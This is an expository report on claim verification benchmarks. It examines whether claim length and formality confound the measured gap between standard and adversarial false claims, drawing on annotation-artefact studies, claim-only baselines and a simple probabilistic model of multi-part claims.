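# Length and formality as confounds in adversarial tests of claim verification

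## Claim verification and the problem of wording

Claim verification is the task of deciding whether a given body of evidence supports a claim. The verifier may be a person or a language model, and its decision is called a verdict. Journalists do this by hand when they fact-check. Researchers have tried to automate it for encyclopaedia articles, scientific tables and charts, and reports of clinical trials. They measure progress with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of claims, each paired with its evidence and the correct verdict.

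Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) built *FEVER*, one of the most widely used claim verification datasets, from Wikipedia. Its 185,445 claims average 9.4 tokens (roughly, words), and each is labelled supported, refuted, or not enough information. Some claims need more than one source. For example, supporting the claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the United States requires one page that places the riots in Los Angeles County and another that gives the county's rank. Other claims depend on how strictly a reader treats the evidence. A sentence describing Shakira as a Colombian singer does not refute "Shakira is Canadian", since people can hold two citizenships, and Thorne and colleagues wanted annotators to mark such claims as not enough information.

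Some benchmarks allow only two verdicts, so they need a rule for claims that the evidence neither fully supports nor contradicts. *When Verification Fails* (Liu, Rao and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models as scientific verifiers, adopts the closed-world assumption, a strict rule that accepts a claim only if the evidence supports every part of it and otherwise rejects it. Under this rule, "Shakira is Canadian" is rejected. In this usage, a false claim has at least one part, called the violation, that the evidence contradicts or leaves unsupported.

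One of their examples uses the eligibility criteria of a breast-cancer trial. It comes from *NLI4CT* (Jullien, Valentino and colleagues, 2023), an earlier benchmark of 2,400 expert-written statements about such trials, each of which either follows from the trial report or contradicts it. To enter this trial, a patient must have confirmed invasive breast cancer, a primary tumour larger than 2 cm, and an excess of HER2, a protein that drives the growth of some breast tumours. She must have had no earlier treatment for breast cancer. The criteria also include the line "only Japanese women are eligible".

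The true claim in the example is that patients must have confirmed HER2-positive invasive breast cancer and a primary tumour larger than 2 cm to take part. The evidence has a line for each requirement, so a correct verifier accepts the claim. A claim that the tumour must be larger than 5 cm (an example invented for this report) is false, and a verifier can reject it by checking only the line on tumour size.

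### Separate scores for true and false claims

Accuracy is the share of claims on which the verdict is correct. A single figure for a whole benchmark can hide a large difference between accuracy on true claims and accuracy on false ones. A verifier that rejected everything would get the 5 cm claim right and the 2 cm claim wrong. On a benchmark with equal numbers of true and false claims, it would score 50% overall but 0% on the true claims and 100% on the false ones, so it would seem perfect to anyone who looked only at the false claims.

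Real models can lean the same way. When Liu and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on claims about charts, it rejected 94.8% of the ordinary false claims but accepted only 52.6% of the true ones. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, found a starker case in a related task. They gave models engineering problems, some of which described physically impossible designs. OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna rejected 19 of 20 steel beams loaded beyond the point of collapse, but it solved only 2 of the 20 valid beams and wrongly flagged 18 of the 38 valid designs in the main test. Anthropic's Opus 5 did almost the opposite, solving all 20 valid beams but rejecting only 1 of the 20 impossible ones.

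A model that tends to reject any claim can score as high on false claims as one that detects errors well. Their scores differ only on true claims.

### Standard and adversarial negatives

Researchers call false claims negatives. The 5 cm claim is a standard negative, meaning that someone made it false by changing one easily checked element, such as a number or a name. In *SemEval-2024 Task 2*, Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2024) produced negatives of this type, among others, for an extended version of the clinical-trial benchmark. One of them changed the length of a treatment protocol from 14 days to 3 hours.

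Such claims have a weakness as test material, because a verifier can pass by checking only the most prominent part. Some evidence suggests that existing benchmarks allow this. In *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to generate structured reasoning for 24,000 examples from nine datasets. Most of the reasoning extracted a piece of evidence directly, and the examples rarely required reasoning across several sentences or with numbers. The reasoning came from one fairly small model, so it is a rough guide to what the examples demand, but it fits how people construct standard negatives.

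Scores on some benchmarks have come close to the maximum. *SciTrue* (2026), which describes an entry in a scientific claim validation competition, reports a score of 96.2 on the development data after its authors added GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 to the system. They attribute most of the remaining errors to the benchmark rather than the models. When scores are this high, a benchmark reveals little about where a verifier would fail.

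The usual response is to build an adversarial benchmark, with items written to target a suspected weakness, and test whether models still score highly. This approach predates current models. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Artzi and colleagues (2020) manually made small changes to existing test items, in most cases changing the correct answer, and performance dropped by as much as 25% on some datasets.

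An adversarial test of claim verification can target the wording or the logic. In *FACTEVAL*, Mamta and Cocarascu (2025) held the evidence and the correct verdict fixed and changed the claim's wording, for instance by turning "did not" into "didn't" or adding typing errors. Liu and colleagues targeted the logic, looking for false claims that would get past a verifier that checks only the prominent part of a claim.

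*When Verification Fails* includes a false claim about the breast-cancer trial. In paraphrase, it states that women with HER2-positive invasive breast cancer and a primary tumour larger than 2 cm can enrol whatever their geographic or ethnic background. The disease and tumour size are correct, so a verifier that checks only those details will accept the claim. To reject it, the verifier must also check the closing phrase, find the line about Japanese women, and infer that this restriction means the trial is not open to women of every background. The claim is an adversarial negative, a false claim designed to be hard to reject. Here the difficulty is meant to come from having to combine several pieces of evidence to refute the claim.

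The example falls somewhat short of that intention, since the line about Japanese women contradicts the claim by itself. The study's formal definition allows this as long as the evidence still supports the most prominent part of the claim, but the prompt for the generating model required claims that no single sentence could refute. The claim is still logically harder than the 5 cm one, mostly because of the position of the violation and a small inference about what "only" rules out, and much less because of any need to combine scattered facts.

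The accuracy gap is a verifier's accuracy on standard negatives minus its accuracy on adversarial negatives. On the clinical-trial claims, for example, Gemini 3.0 Flash rejected 86.6% of the standard negatives and 73.9% of the adversarial ones, a gap of 12.7 percentage points. A verifier that rejected everything would have a gap of zero, so the gap should be reported with the score on true claims.

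### Wording as a rival explanation

The two false claims about the trial differ in length as well as logic. The 5 cm claim is as long as the true claim because it changes only a number, while the adversarial negative is longer.

| Claim about the trial | Correct verdict | Evidence that settles it | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients must have a tumour over 2 cm | Accept | A matching line for each requirement | 26 words |
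| Patients must have a tumour over 5 cm (invented illustration) | Reject | The line on tumour size | 26 words |
| Women with a tumour over 2 cm can enrol whatever their background | Reject | The line on Japanese women | 32 words |

*(The first column shortens the claims; the word counts refer to their full wording.)*

The six-word difference is not unique to this example. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their adversarial negatives tend to be longer than the standard ones, which they attribute to the more complex structure of the claims.

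The tone also differs, though less clearly. The adversarial negative ends like an official notice, describing women as "eligible for enrollment regardless of their geographic or ethnic background". The true claim and the 5 cm claim both contain the laboratory phrase "histologically or cytologically confirmed", which the adversarial negative omits. Which wording is more formal depends on whether one gives more weight to administrative or clinical language.

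A claim's surface form is its wording, including length, tone, vocabulary and sentence structure, as distinct from what it asserts. Formality is the aspect of surface form that describes how closely the wording follows academic, clinical or official style instead of everyday speech. A writer can change the surface form without changing the assertion. For example, "Women of any background can join if they have HER2-positive invasive breast cancer and a primary tumour over 2 cm" makes essentially the same false assertion as the adversarial negative in 20 words, fewer than the true claim has.

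A model might reject the 5 cm claim but accept the one about ethnic background because the second violation is harder to find. It might also do so because the second claim is longer or sounds more official. Wording is therefore a possible confound, a difference between two test conditions, other than the one under study, that could produce the result. The 12.7-point gap is compatible with any of these explanations or a mixture of them. Extra length might have no effect when the error is a wrong number in plain view, but make an incorrect qualifying phrase at the end of a sentence much harder to catch.

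In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking*, a survey by a different group, Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025) set two conditions for a useful adversarial claim. It must stay fluent and keep its correct label, so that a failure reflects faulty reasoning rather than sensitivity to noise. The claim about ethnic background meets both conditions, since it is good English and plainly false, but it differs from the 5 cm claim in length and tone. Comparing two groups of false claims also requires either matching their surface form or measuring the effect of any mismatch.

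Jullien and colleagues (2023), who built the original clinical-trial benchmark, had annotators write a true statement first and then turn it into a false one. They encouraged annotators to keep the style and length of the original so that wording would not give the label away. This protects the comparison between true and false statements, but not a later comparison between two groups of false claims when one comes from a new process. The adversarial negatives in *When Verification Fails* came from a language model, GPT-5-mini. Claim length can easily depend on how the claims are produced. In *M4FC* (2025), a multilingual fact-checking dataset, automatically generated true claims average 109 characters, while real ones average 77.

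Confounds like this are a familiar worry in language model testing. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and recommended that benchmark authors measure only the phenomenon they care about. In one of their examples, 21.1% of the benchmarks required answers in a specific format that can itself be hard for a model, so a low score might reflect trouble with the format rather than the problem. They advise testing the unwanted skill separately. The counterpart for wording is a rephrasing control, in which a researcher rewords a claim without changing what it asserts and records the effect on the verdict. Liu, Rao and colleagues ran one on a sample of their standard negatives and concluded that surface form does not explain the gap.

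The right remedy depends on why models fail on adversarial claims. If hidden violations cause the failures, developers need to improve models' reasoning so that they check every part of a claim. If length or tone causes them, a model may reason adequately but have learned from its training text to associate certain kinds of wording with truth. Better reasoning exercises would then not fix the problem, and the more promising remedy would be training text in which both true and false claims vary in length and style. The adversarial claims may also be poorly matched to the standard ones, in which case the benchmark needs repair before its scores can guide either effort.

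If official phrasing were enough to make an automatic checker accept a claim, a person could get a false statement about trial eligibility past it by rewriting a crude error in the style of a trial registry, without having to construct a subtle one.

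## How length and wording become tied to falsehood in a dataset

Benchmark builders rarely find enough ready-made false claims about a given piece of evidence, so they ask people or language models to write them. Anyone who writes hundreds of false claims falls into habits that leave patterns in the wording. Researchers use the term "annotation artefacts" for patterns that come from how a dataset was built. These artefacts let a classifier guess the correct verdict without checking the claim against the evidence.

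### Annotators' habits

Some of the clearest evidence comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. Claim verification has the same form, with the evidence as premise and the claim as hypothesis. To build SNLI, a large dataset for this task, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each of the three labels. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67% of the test items correctly, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label.

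Length also varied with the label. Neutral hypotheses, which the premise neither supports nor rules out, had a median length of 9 tokens, while 60% of entailed hypotheses had 7 or fewer. Half of all hypotheses with at least 12 tokens were neutral. This is probably because workers took shortcuts. They could write an entailed sentence by deleting words from the premise, and 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contained only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. For a neutral sentence, they could add a purpose that the premise did not mention. They may have got this idea from the instructions, where the sample premise was about two dogs running through a field and the sample neutral hypothesis had puppies running "to catch a stick".

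Under the closed-world assumption, a neutral hypothesis counts as a false claim. A two-verdict benchmark built this way would therefore start with an unplanned surplus of long false claims. A fixed template can tie length and wording to falsehood even more closely. If a template adds an exception clause to false items only, both the clause and its length reveal the label.

Using language models as writers does not solve the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) repeated the hypothesis-only test on three datasets written by language models and found artefacts there too. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences also did much better on other models' sentences than on the human-written SNLI. Different models seem to produce some of the same artefacts, so adding a second model as a writer may not remove them.

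When true and false claims come from different sources, any difference in style becomes a clue to the label. In the scientific-table claims used by Liu and colleagues, the true claims are sentences from research papers, the standard negatives came from the older OpenAI model InstructGPT, and the adversarial negatives came from GPT-5-mini. For the chart claims, experts wrote the true claims and rewrote them to make the standard negatives, so only the adversarial negatives came from a model.

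### Verdicts without evidence

A claim-only baseline is a classifier trained to predict verdicts from claims without their evidence. If it beats guessing, something in the claims predicts the verdict.

Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, ran this test on FEVER, the Wikipedia benchmark. BERT, an early language model, reached 61.7% accuracy on claims alone, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and was only 8 points behind a leading system that read the evidence. Negation provided much of the clue, because annotators often made a claim false by negating it. In the training data, 83% of claims containing "did not" were labeled refuted, as were 90% of those containing "yet to".

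A claim-only classifier can also succeed by using facts learned in training. A model trained on Wikipedia could reject "Telemundo is an English-language television network" without evidence, because its training text included the fact that the network broadcasts in Spanish. To separate the effects of knowledge and wording, Schuster and colleagues trained a simpler classifier twice, once with word representations learned from a large body of text and once with random ones that contained no knowledge. Accuracy fell only from 57.3% to 54.1%, so most of that classifier's success came from patterns in the claims.

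Schuster and colleagues then built a test set in which the claim alone does not predict the verdict. For the claim that Telemundo is an English-language network, they wrote an opposite claim, that it is Spanish-language, and altered evidence that describes it as English-language. Each claim appears twice, once with evidence that supports it and once with evidence that refutes it. On the newly written pairs, BERT with evidence scored 58.3%, down from 86.2% on ordinary FEVER claims with the same two verdicts. The drop probably overstates the effect of wording, since the altered evidence often contradicts real-world facts that a model may have learned. When they reweighted the training data so that phrases such as "did not" no longer predicted a verdict, BERT's score on the new pairs rose by only 3.3 points.

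Later classifiers still do well without evidence. The table combines results from *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) with baselines from *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026). Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues measured those baselines before they rewrote any claims persuasively. FEVEROUS is a later benchmark with longer claims and evidence that includes tables and lists.

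| Source | Classifier | Dataset | Claim only | With evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Elastic weight consolidation* | RoBERTa | FEVER, three verdicts | 61.5% | 88.9% |
| *Elastic weight consolidation* | RoBERTa | FEVER, two verdicts | 79.1% | 92.2% |
| Leite and colleagues | RoBERTa | FEVER, two verdicts | 81.4% | 94.3% |
| Leite and colleagues | Mistral-7B | FEVER, two verdicts | 84.4% | 91.4% |
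| Leite and colleagues | RoBERTa | FEVEROUS, two verdicts | 64.1% | 89.4% |
| Leite and colleagues | Mistral-7B | FEVEROUS, two verdicts | 64.5% | 88.6% |

Mistral-7B's score drops by only 7 points on FEVER when the evidence is removed, but by 24 on FEVEROUS. FEVEROUS claims are about three times as long, averaging 24.9 tokens against 8.4, so longer claims do not necessarily make the verdict easier to predict without evidence. Length predicts the verdict only if true and false claims within a dataset differ in length.

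### Truthfulness and hallucination datasets

The same problem has turned up in recent tests of whether models tell the truth. TruthfulQA asks questions that tempt people into common misconceptions. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6% on the benchmark's multiple-choice version with the question hidden. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* explained part of the reason. Many of the reference answers were paraphrases of one another, written for grading free-form responses, so a model that saw all the options together could often do well by picking the odd one out.

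The new official version, which has two options per question, also has a leak. *Judging by the Cover*, an audit from September 2026, gave a basic classifier six surface features of each answer, including its word count, its hedging and whether it opened with a negation. The classifier separated true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy, again without the question. True answers tended to be longer and more hedged, and 25% of them opened with a negation, against 6% of the false ones.

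The audit found a larger leak in HaluEval, a benchmark for detecting hallucinations (fluent but false output) in which ChatGPT generated the false answers. On its question-answering part, the six features reached an AUC of 0.973, mainly because of length. AUC is the probability that a score ranks a random false item above a random true one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. False answers are longer than true ones in HaluEval but shorter in TruthfulQA. Negation is also inconsistent, since it points to falsehood in FEVER and to truth in TruthfulQA. These cues reflect how people built each dataset and cannot serve as general signs of falsehood.

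A model tested on a dataset with a leak may not exploit it. In the audit, Llama-3.2-3B, trained as a classifier on TruthfulQA, scored only 26.7% on a separate test whose surface cues favored the wrong answers, so it had clearly learned the cues. But the auditors also cut TruthfulQA from 790 pairs of answers to 476, which lowered the AUC of the six features from 0.715 to 0.528. The ranking of 14 models hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.915), so a leak can raise scores without changing which model looks best.

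Deleting examples to clean a dataset can introduce new cues. Gururangan and colleagues pointed out that removing every contradiction containing the word "no" makes the word a sign of the other two labels. The TruthfulQA auditors dealt with this by refitting their classifier after each deletion. When they instead deleted pairs in a fixed order, the AUC never fell below 0.583. Even with refitting, the method protects only against the six features it measures.

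The way answers are labelled can also tie length to falsehood. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) studied models' answers to factual questions. Many earlier studies had labelled such answers with ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. ROUGE penalises extra words, so a full sentence that correctly dates *Pride and Prejudice* to 1813 scores badly if the reference is just "1813". With ROUGE labels, the length of Mistral-7B's answers predicted hallucination with an average AUC of 0.908. With labels from a language model judge, which agreed far better with human raters, the average AUC fell to 0.644, so much of the apparent link between length and falsehood came from the scoring.

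The link that remained may be real. Janiak and colleagues suggest that models add context to keep a wrong answer coherent, and that one mistake leads to others. *HalluCXR* (2026) found an even stronger link in models that interpret chest X-rays, with an AUC of 0.782 for length alone. Simple arithmetic may explain some of it. If, for illustration, each statement in a response has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, a response with 5 statements has a 23% chance of containing an error, and one with 20 has a 64% chance. Longer claims are also more likely to be labeled false under the closed-world assumption, because each added part may lack support in the evidence. A verifier that scores long claims as less likely to be true would then be using a real pattern, but it still would not be checking the evidence.

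### Two problems and their diagnostics

Most of these studies concern wording that predicts whether an item is true or false. Such wording inflates scores, because a verifier can get credit for a verdict it reached without the evidence. The accuracy gap has a different problem, because the two groups of false claims it compares differ in wording.

Style can differ between true and false claims without differing between standard and adversarial negatives, and the reverse can also happen. If "did not" appeared equally often in standard and adversarial negatives but seldom in true claims, it would raise the scores on both kinds of negatives and might barely change the gap between them. Conversely, true claims and standard negatives could match perfectly in style while the adversarial negatives ran ten words longer. A claim-only classifier trained on the true claims and standard negatives would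 not detect this difference.

The basic check for the first problem is a claim-only baseline, and a length-only baseline narrows down the cause. The researcher trains a classifier on word count alone, using one part of the data, and tests it on the rest. If it does nearly as well as the claim-only classifier, length accounts for most of the leak. In *HalluCXR*, a model using length alone reached an AUC of 0.843, and adding three other features, including the model's confidence, raised it only to 0.858.

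A single length cut-off that flags only long responses can miss errors in short ones. When *HalluCXR* divided responses into five groups by length, the hallucination rate was 59.1% in the shortest group, fell to 34.6% in the next, and then rose to 97.3% in the longest. One model that gave short and often wrong answers raised the rate in the shortest group.

For the accuracy gap, the researcher needs to compare the lengths of standard and adversarial negatives, both on average and across the whole distribution. A classifier can also test whether length alone distinguishes the two kinds of false claim. Giving it the full text is less informative because the claims differ in content by design. It might learn that words such as "regardless" mark an adversarial negative, and those words may be part of the error.

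A difference in length between standard and adversarial negatives distorts the gap in their rejection rates only if length also affects the verdict. Suppose a verifier rejects 90% of short false claims and 80% of long ones, however well hidden the error is. If 80% of the standard negatives are short and 80% of the adversarial negatives are long, the verifier will reject 88% of the standard negatives and 82% of the adversarial ones, a 6-point gap due to length alone. If the verifier instead rejected long claims more often than short ones, the gap would understate how much hiding the errors lowers the rejection rate.

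### When length comes from the error itself

Whether researchers should remove a difference in length depends on its source. Sometimes the source is the model that wrote the claims. GPT-5-mini, for example, might tend to use long official phrases whatever kind of error the prompt specifies. Length is then a confound, and researchers can shorten the claims without losing anything the benchmark is meant to test.

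In other cases, the error itself takes more words to state. A claim that misstates the relation between two trial results has to mention both results, whereas a claim with one wrong number needs only that number. The added length may in turn affect the verifier's verdict. Length would then be what statisticians call a mediator, a variable that carries part of the effect under study. Shortening the claim might delete one of the two results, and the claim would no longer contain the same error.

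The extra length of the false claim about the breast-cancer trial comes partly from the error and partly from the style. The claim ends with a seven-word phrase, "regardless of their geographic or ethnic background". Without it, the claim would have 25 words, one fewer than the true claim, so the phrase accounts for all the extra length. The plainer version in the previous section makes the same error in three words, "of any background". By this rough count, three of the seven words are needed for the error and four are style. Cutting the whole phrase would remove the error along with the extra length.

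Liu and colleagues attribute the extra length to the claims' structure. This is plausible because they prompted GPT-5-mini to keep the facts of the original claim and introduce an error in how those facts fit together, which will often add words.

Some of their errors shorten a claim or leave its length unchanged. The list of errors for clinical trials includes leaving out a qualifier. If the evidence covers only patients over 65, cutting "The drug reduced pain in patients over 65" (an invented example) to "The drug reduced pain" makes the claim false under the closed-world assumption. Another of their errors turns a 17-word sentence into a false one of the same length. The original sentence, which is supported by a table of results for image models, says that one configuration using a method called TVmax was the most accurate. The corrupted version says that such configurations are consistently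 the most accurate across all settings. To reject it, a verifier must compare rows from several settings and notice that one setting has no TVmax result.

An error that involves several facts therefore does not have to make a claim longer. Comparing lengths separately for each type of error can help show where the extra words come from. If adversarial negatives that only omit a qualifier are also longer than the standard ones, the writer's style must be adding words. If only the claims that add a relation are longer, the error probably accounts for more of the extra length. A regression that adjusts for total word count cannot make this distinction, because it counts the three words that express the error in the trial claim the same way as the four that do not.

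## How a longer claim changes a verdict

A claim can grow longer through padding, which adds words but no assertions, or through elaboration, which adds assertions for the verifier to check. The invented claims below are all false because the breast-cancer trial requires a tumour larger than 2 cm, not 5 cm.

| Version | Claim | Words | Assertions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Patients must have a tumour larger than 5 cm to take part. | 12 | 1 |
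| Padded | In order to be able to take part in the trial, patients must have a tumour that is larger than 5 cm. | 22 | 1 |
| Elaborated | Patients must have confirmed invasive breast cancer, no earlier treatment for it, and a tumour larger than 5 cm to take part. | 22 | 3 |

The padded and elaborated versions have the same word count, so recording only length would not distinguish them, even though the padded claim needs one check against the trial's criteria and the elaborated one needs three.

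Counting assertions is less exact than counting words. In an example from *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (Lu, Ziems and colleagues, 2025), four methods split the same two sentences about the tennis player Gabriela Sabatini into 2, 7, 8 and 11 statements.

A short phrase that looks like padding can also add an assertion. For example, a claim that begins "According to the investigators" is also a claim about what the investigators said. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) describes a checking system that runs an extra review when a claim contains wording such as "said" or "according to". The system can then withhold its verdict if the cited passages do not establish who made the statement and when.

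### A model of a claim with several parts

To model how elaboration can affect a verdict, suppose a claim has k parts and the verifier rejects the claim if it faults any of them. One part is the violation, which the verifier catches with probability d. The verifier also wrongly faults each sound part with probability f (a false alarm).

The verifier accepts this false claim only if it misses the violation and raises no false alarm on the other k − 1 parts. If its judgements of the parts are independent, it rejects the claim with probability

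1 − (1 − d)(1 − f)^(k−1)

The verifier accepts a wholly true claim of k parts with probability (1 − f)^k. The table uses d = 0.8 and f = 0.03, but in the last column d falls by 0.05 with each added part.

| Parts (k) | True claims accepted | False claims rejected, d constant | False claims rejected, d falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 2 | 94.1% | 80.6% | 75.8% |
| 3 | 91.3% | 81.2% | 71.8% |
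| 4 | 88.5% | 81.7% | 68.1% |
| 5 | 85.9% | 82.3% | 64.6% |

If d, the verifier's chance of catching the violation, stays constant, a longer false claim is slightly easier to reject, because a verifier that misses the violation sometimes rejects the claim anyway on a false alarm. The same false alarms reduce accuracy on true claims much more than they improve it on false ones. If d falls as the claim gets longer, a longer false claim becomes harder to reject.

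The two effects can cancel out. At five parts, a fall in d from 80% to 77.4% brings the rejection rate back to 80%. With a higher false-alarm rate of 10%, d could fall to about 70% and the rejection rate would still be 80%. About 10 of every 100 false claims would then get the right verdict only because of a false alarm. A researcher who tested only false claims would see no effect of length, although acceptance of true claims would have fallen from 90% to 59%.

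Padding leaves k unchanged, so false alarms do not build up in this way. Padding can change the verdict only if the extra words alter d or f.

Published error rates for whole claims, not parts, suggest that the values in the table are plausible. In *When Citations Mislead?* (2026), seven language models checked claims against the full text of court opinions. The models rejected 2.2% of the supported claims. They accepted 4.3% of the claims that the opinion contradicted and 15.4% of those it did not mention, so d depends heavily on the kind of violation.

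Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2026), in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, compared three model judges with human annotators. Each judge wrongly rejected between 3 and 5 of the 55 claims that one annotator considered supported. False alarms can be far more common on difficult material. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 52.6% of true chart claims, which would imply an f of about 19% if each claim had three parts.

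Independence is a strong assumption. A verifier that applies a strict standard to one part of a claim probably applies it to the others too, so false alarms would cluster and build up more slowly than the formula predicts. Language models also do not always combine judgements logically. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) describes tests by Ghosh and colleagues in which mainstream models gave inconsistent answers to complex queries involving logical operations, such as joining statements with "and" or "or".

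### Why a verifier may miss more in a longer claim

One possible reason for d to fall is that the verifier spreads its attention over more parts. For this reason, *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) splits text before checking it, arguing that correct content around an isolated error obscures the error. In its error analysis, *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found a recurring failure of this kind, in which the system treated a complex statement as a single unit and accepted it on evidence for only some of its parts.

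If divided attention were the main problem, checking each part separately should help. The results are mixed:

- In *MiniCheck* (2024), where claims typically contained two to four facts, splitting them changed GPT-4's performance by almost nothing. GPT-4 may have missed little in the whole claims, or better detection may have come with more false alarms.
- *QuanTemp* (2024), a benchmark of numerical claims, reported a 31.6% gain from splitting in macro F1, a score that gives each possible verdict equal weight.
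- *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting numerical claims into sub-questions lowered performance, mainly because some of the questions drew the model's reasoning towards side issues.

*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) partly explains when splitting a claim into sub-claims helps. On one dataset, splitting raised F1 by 0.06 when each sub-claim came with its own evidence, but F1 barely changed when the researchers repeated the whole claim's evidence for each sub-claim. On another dataset, splitting without matched evidence lowered macro F1 by 0.07. The benefit of splitting therefore depends on the evidence as well as on the model's ability to attend to several parts at once.

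A verifier may also stop checking once it has confirmed the most prominent part of a claim. Liu and colleagues call this salient-constraint checking and argue that current models verify claims this way by default. They suggest that models learn this habit from scientific text, where the main point of a claim usually has direct support and hidden violations are rare.

Stopping early makes a verifier accept more true claims as well as more false ones, whereas a general loss of attention, which lowers d, increases only the acceptance of false claims. For the five-part claim with d = 0.8 and f = 0.03, a verifier that stops after the most prominent part 20% of the time rejects 66% of false claims instead of 82% if the violation is in one of the less prominent parts. It also accepts 88% of true claims instead of 86%, because it has fewer chances to raise a false alarm.

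Liu and colleagues looked for early stopping in the models' written reasoning about clinical-trial claims. They had a language model score each piece of reasoning from 0 to 100 for how fully it checked the claim. On adversarial negatives, Gemini 3.0 Flash averaged 91.4 when it correctly rejected the claim and 65.1 when it wrongly accepted it. For standard negatives, the averages were 83.0 and 61.9. These differences are consistent with early stopping but do not show that it caused the errors, because reasoning that finds a violation in a less prominent part of the claim must have checked that part, which itself raises the score.

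Gemini's overall average was also higher on adversarial negatives than on standard ones (84.9 vs. 80.1). Gemini seems to have checked more thoroughly when claims were more complex, which would partly offset any tendency to stop early.

They also found that true claims combining several pieces of evidence had a higher average acceptance rate across models than ordinary true claims. Neither early stopping nor a build-up of false alarms explains this. In the k-part model, adding parts can never raise acceptance of true claims, and constant early stopping would only keep it at the level for one part. The main facts in these claims may have been easier to confirm, or the models may have leaned towards accepting claims of this type.

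Liu and colleagues also tried to make Gemini 3.0 Flash check every part of each claim by telling it to list the parts and apply the closed-world rule. Gemini then rejected more adversarial negatives but accepted fewer true claims, as the model predicts if fuller checking catches more violations and raises more false alarms. Listing the parts did not lead to more rejections by itself. When they combined it with a lenient rule, under which Gemini should reject a claim only if the evidence contradicts it, Gemini was more permissive than under any other prompt.

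### Retrieval and learned preferences

Some verifiers receive the evidence with the claim, as in the tests by Liu and colleagues. Others have to search for it, and the wording of the claim affects what they find. Keyword search ranks documents by the words they share with the claim, so padding can bring in documents that match only the filler. Elaboration adds parts to the claim that each need evidence. If a search finds adequate evidence for each part 90% of the time, independently, it will find adequate evidence for every part of a five-part claim only 59% of the time. Under the closed-world rule, the verifier would reject the other 41% of these claims, including true ones.

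Poor retrieval can greatly reduce accuracy. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, tested nine systems on four datasets. Replacing the retrieved evidence with evidence chosen by annotators raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points. On a dataset of climate claims from social media, adding retrieved evidence made language models less accurate than they were with the claim alone. Usmanova and colleagues did not vary claim length, so their results do not show how much retrieval worsens when a claim gets longer.

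A model may also have learned to link length with a particular verdict. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) created such a link on purpose, using prompts with short examples of one label and long examples of the other. The examples came from a natural language inference dataset and a paraphrase detection dataset. Performance then fell on test items whose length did not match the pattern for their label. An average difference of only a few tokens was enough to create the bias, and more examples could strengthen it. Depending on the examples, the same model could learn to favour either long or short text.

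Some of the clearest evidence on padding comes from models that judge which of two answers is better. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) added redundant but fluent text to one answer and measured how far the judges' decisions shifted towards it. With the baseline method, the shift was between 0.04 and 0.11, on a scale where 1 means every outcome moved. A more robust judging method kept it to 0.02 or less. Choosing between two answers is a different task from checking a claim against evidence, so a preference for longer answers may not carry over.

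### Studies of longer claims

Direct evidence on claim length is scarce, and even large studies of claim features can leave it out. Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025), in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, tested five models on 61,514 claims and annotated features such as topic, numbers and quotations, but not length. In the most direct test of padding in claim verification, which a later section examines, Liu and colleagues reworded standard negatives at greater length. Leite and colleagues also analyse length in their study of persuasive rewriting, which the next section covers.

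The closest study of elaboration is by Lu and colleagues. They started with single facts that human annotators had already labelled true or false, taken from biographies written by ChatGPT and Perplexity AI. They merged the facts in pairs repeatedly to make claims with 2, 4, 8 and 16 facts. A merged claim counted as true only if every fact in it was true.

Lu and colleagues tested three fairly small models and measured confidence as the difference between the probabilities a model gave to "true" and "false". Longer claims did not always lower confidence. When the models could retrieve evidence, Llama 3 8B was most confident about single facts, an older Llama 7B about claims with two facts, and a specially trained T5 about claims with four. Confidence correlated strongly with accuracy (0.88) across models, datasets and claim sizes.

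The effect of elaboration seems to depend on the verifier, but confidence does not show whether longer claims are accepted or rejected more often, because a model can be confident in either verdict. Accuracy is also hard to interpret. Merging facts makes more of the claims false, so a verifier that rejected everything would score higher as claims grew longer.

Llama 3 8B may have rejected nearly every claim in part of the study. Lu and colleagues measured its accuracy after another model had split the merged claims. They tried eight combinations of a standard splitting method and a prompt without retrieved evidence. On four-fact ChatGPT claims, six of the eight scored exactly 83.5%, which suggests that Llama gave almost every claim the same verdict. On four-fact Perplexity claims, all eight scored between 37.8% and 39.2%. Rejecting nearly everything would produce both results if most of the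 ChatGPT claims were false and most of the Perplexity claims were true.

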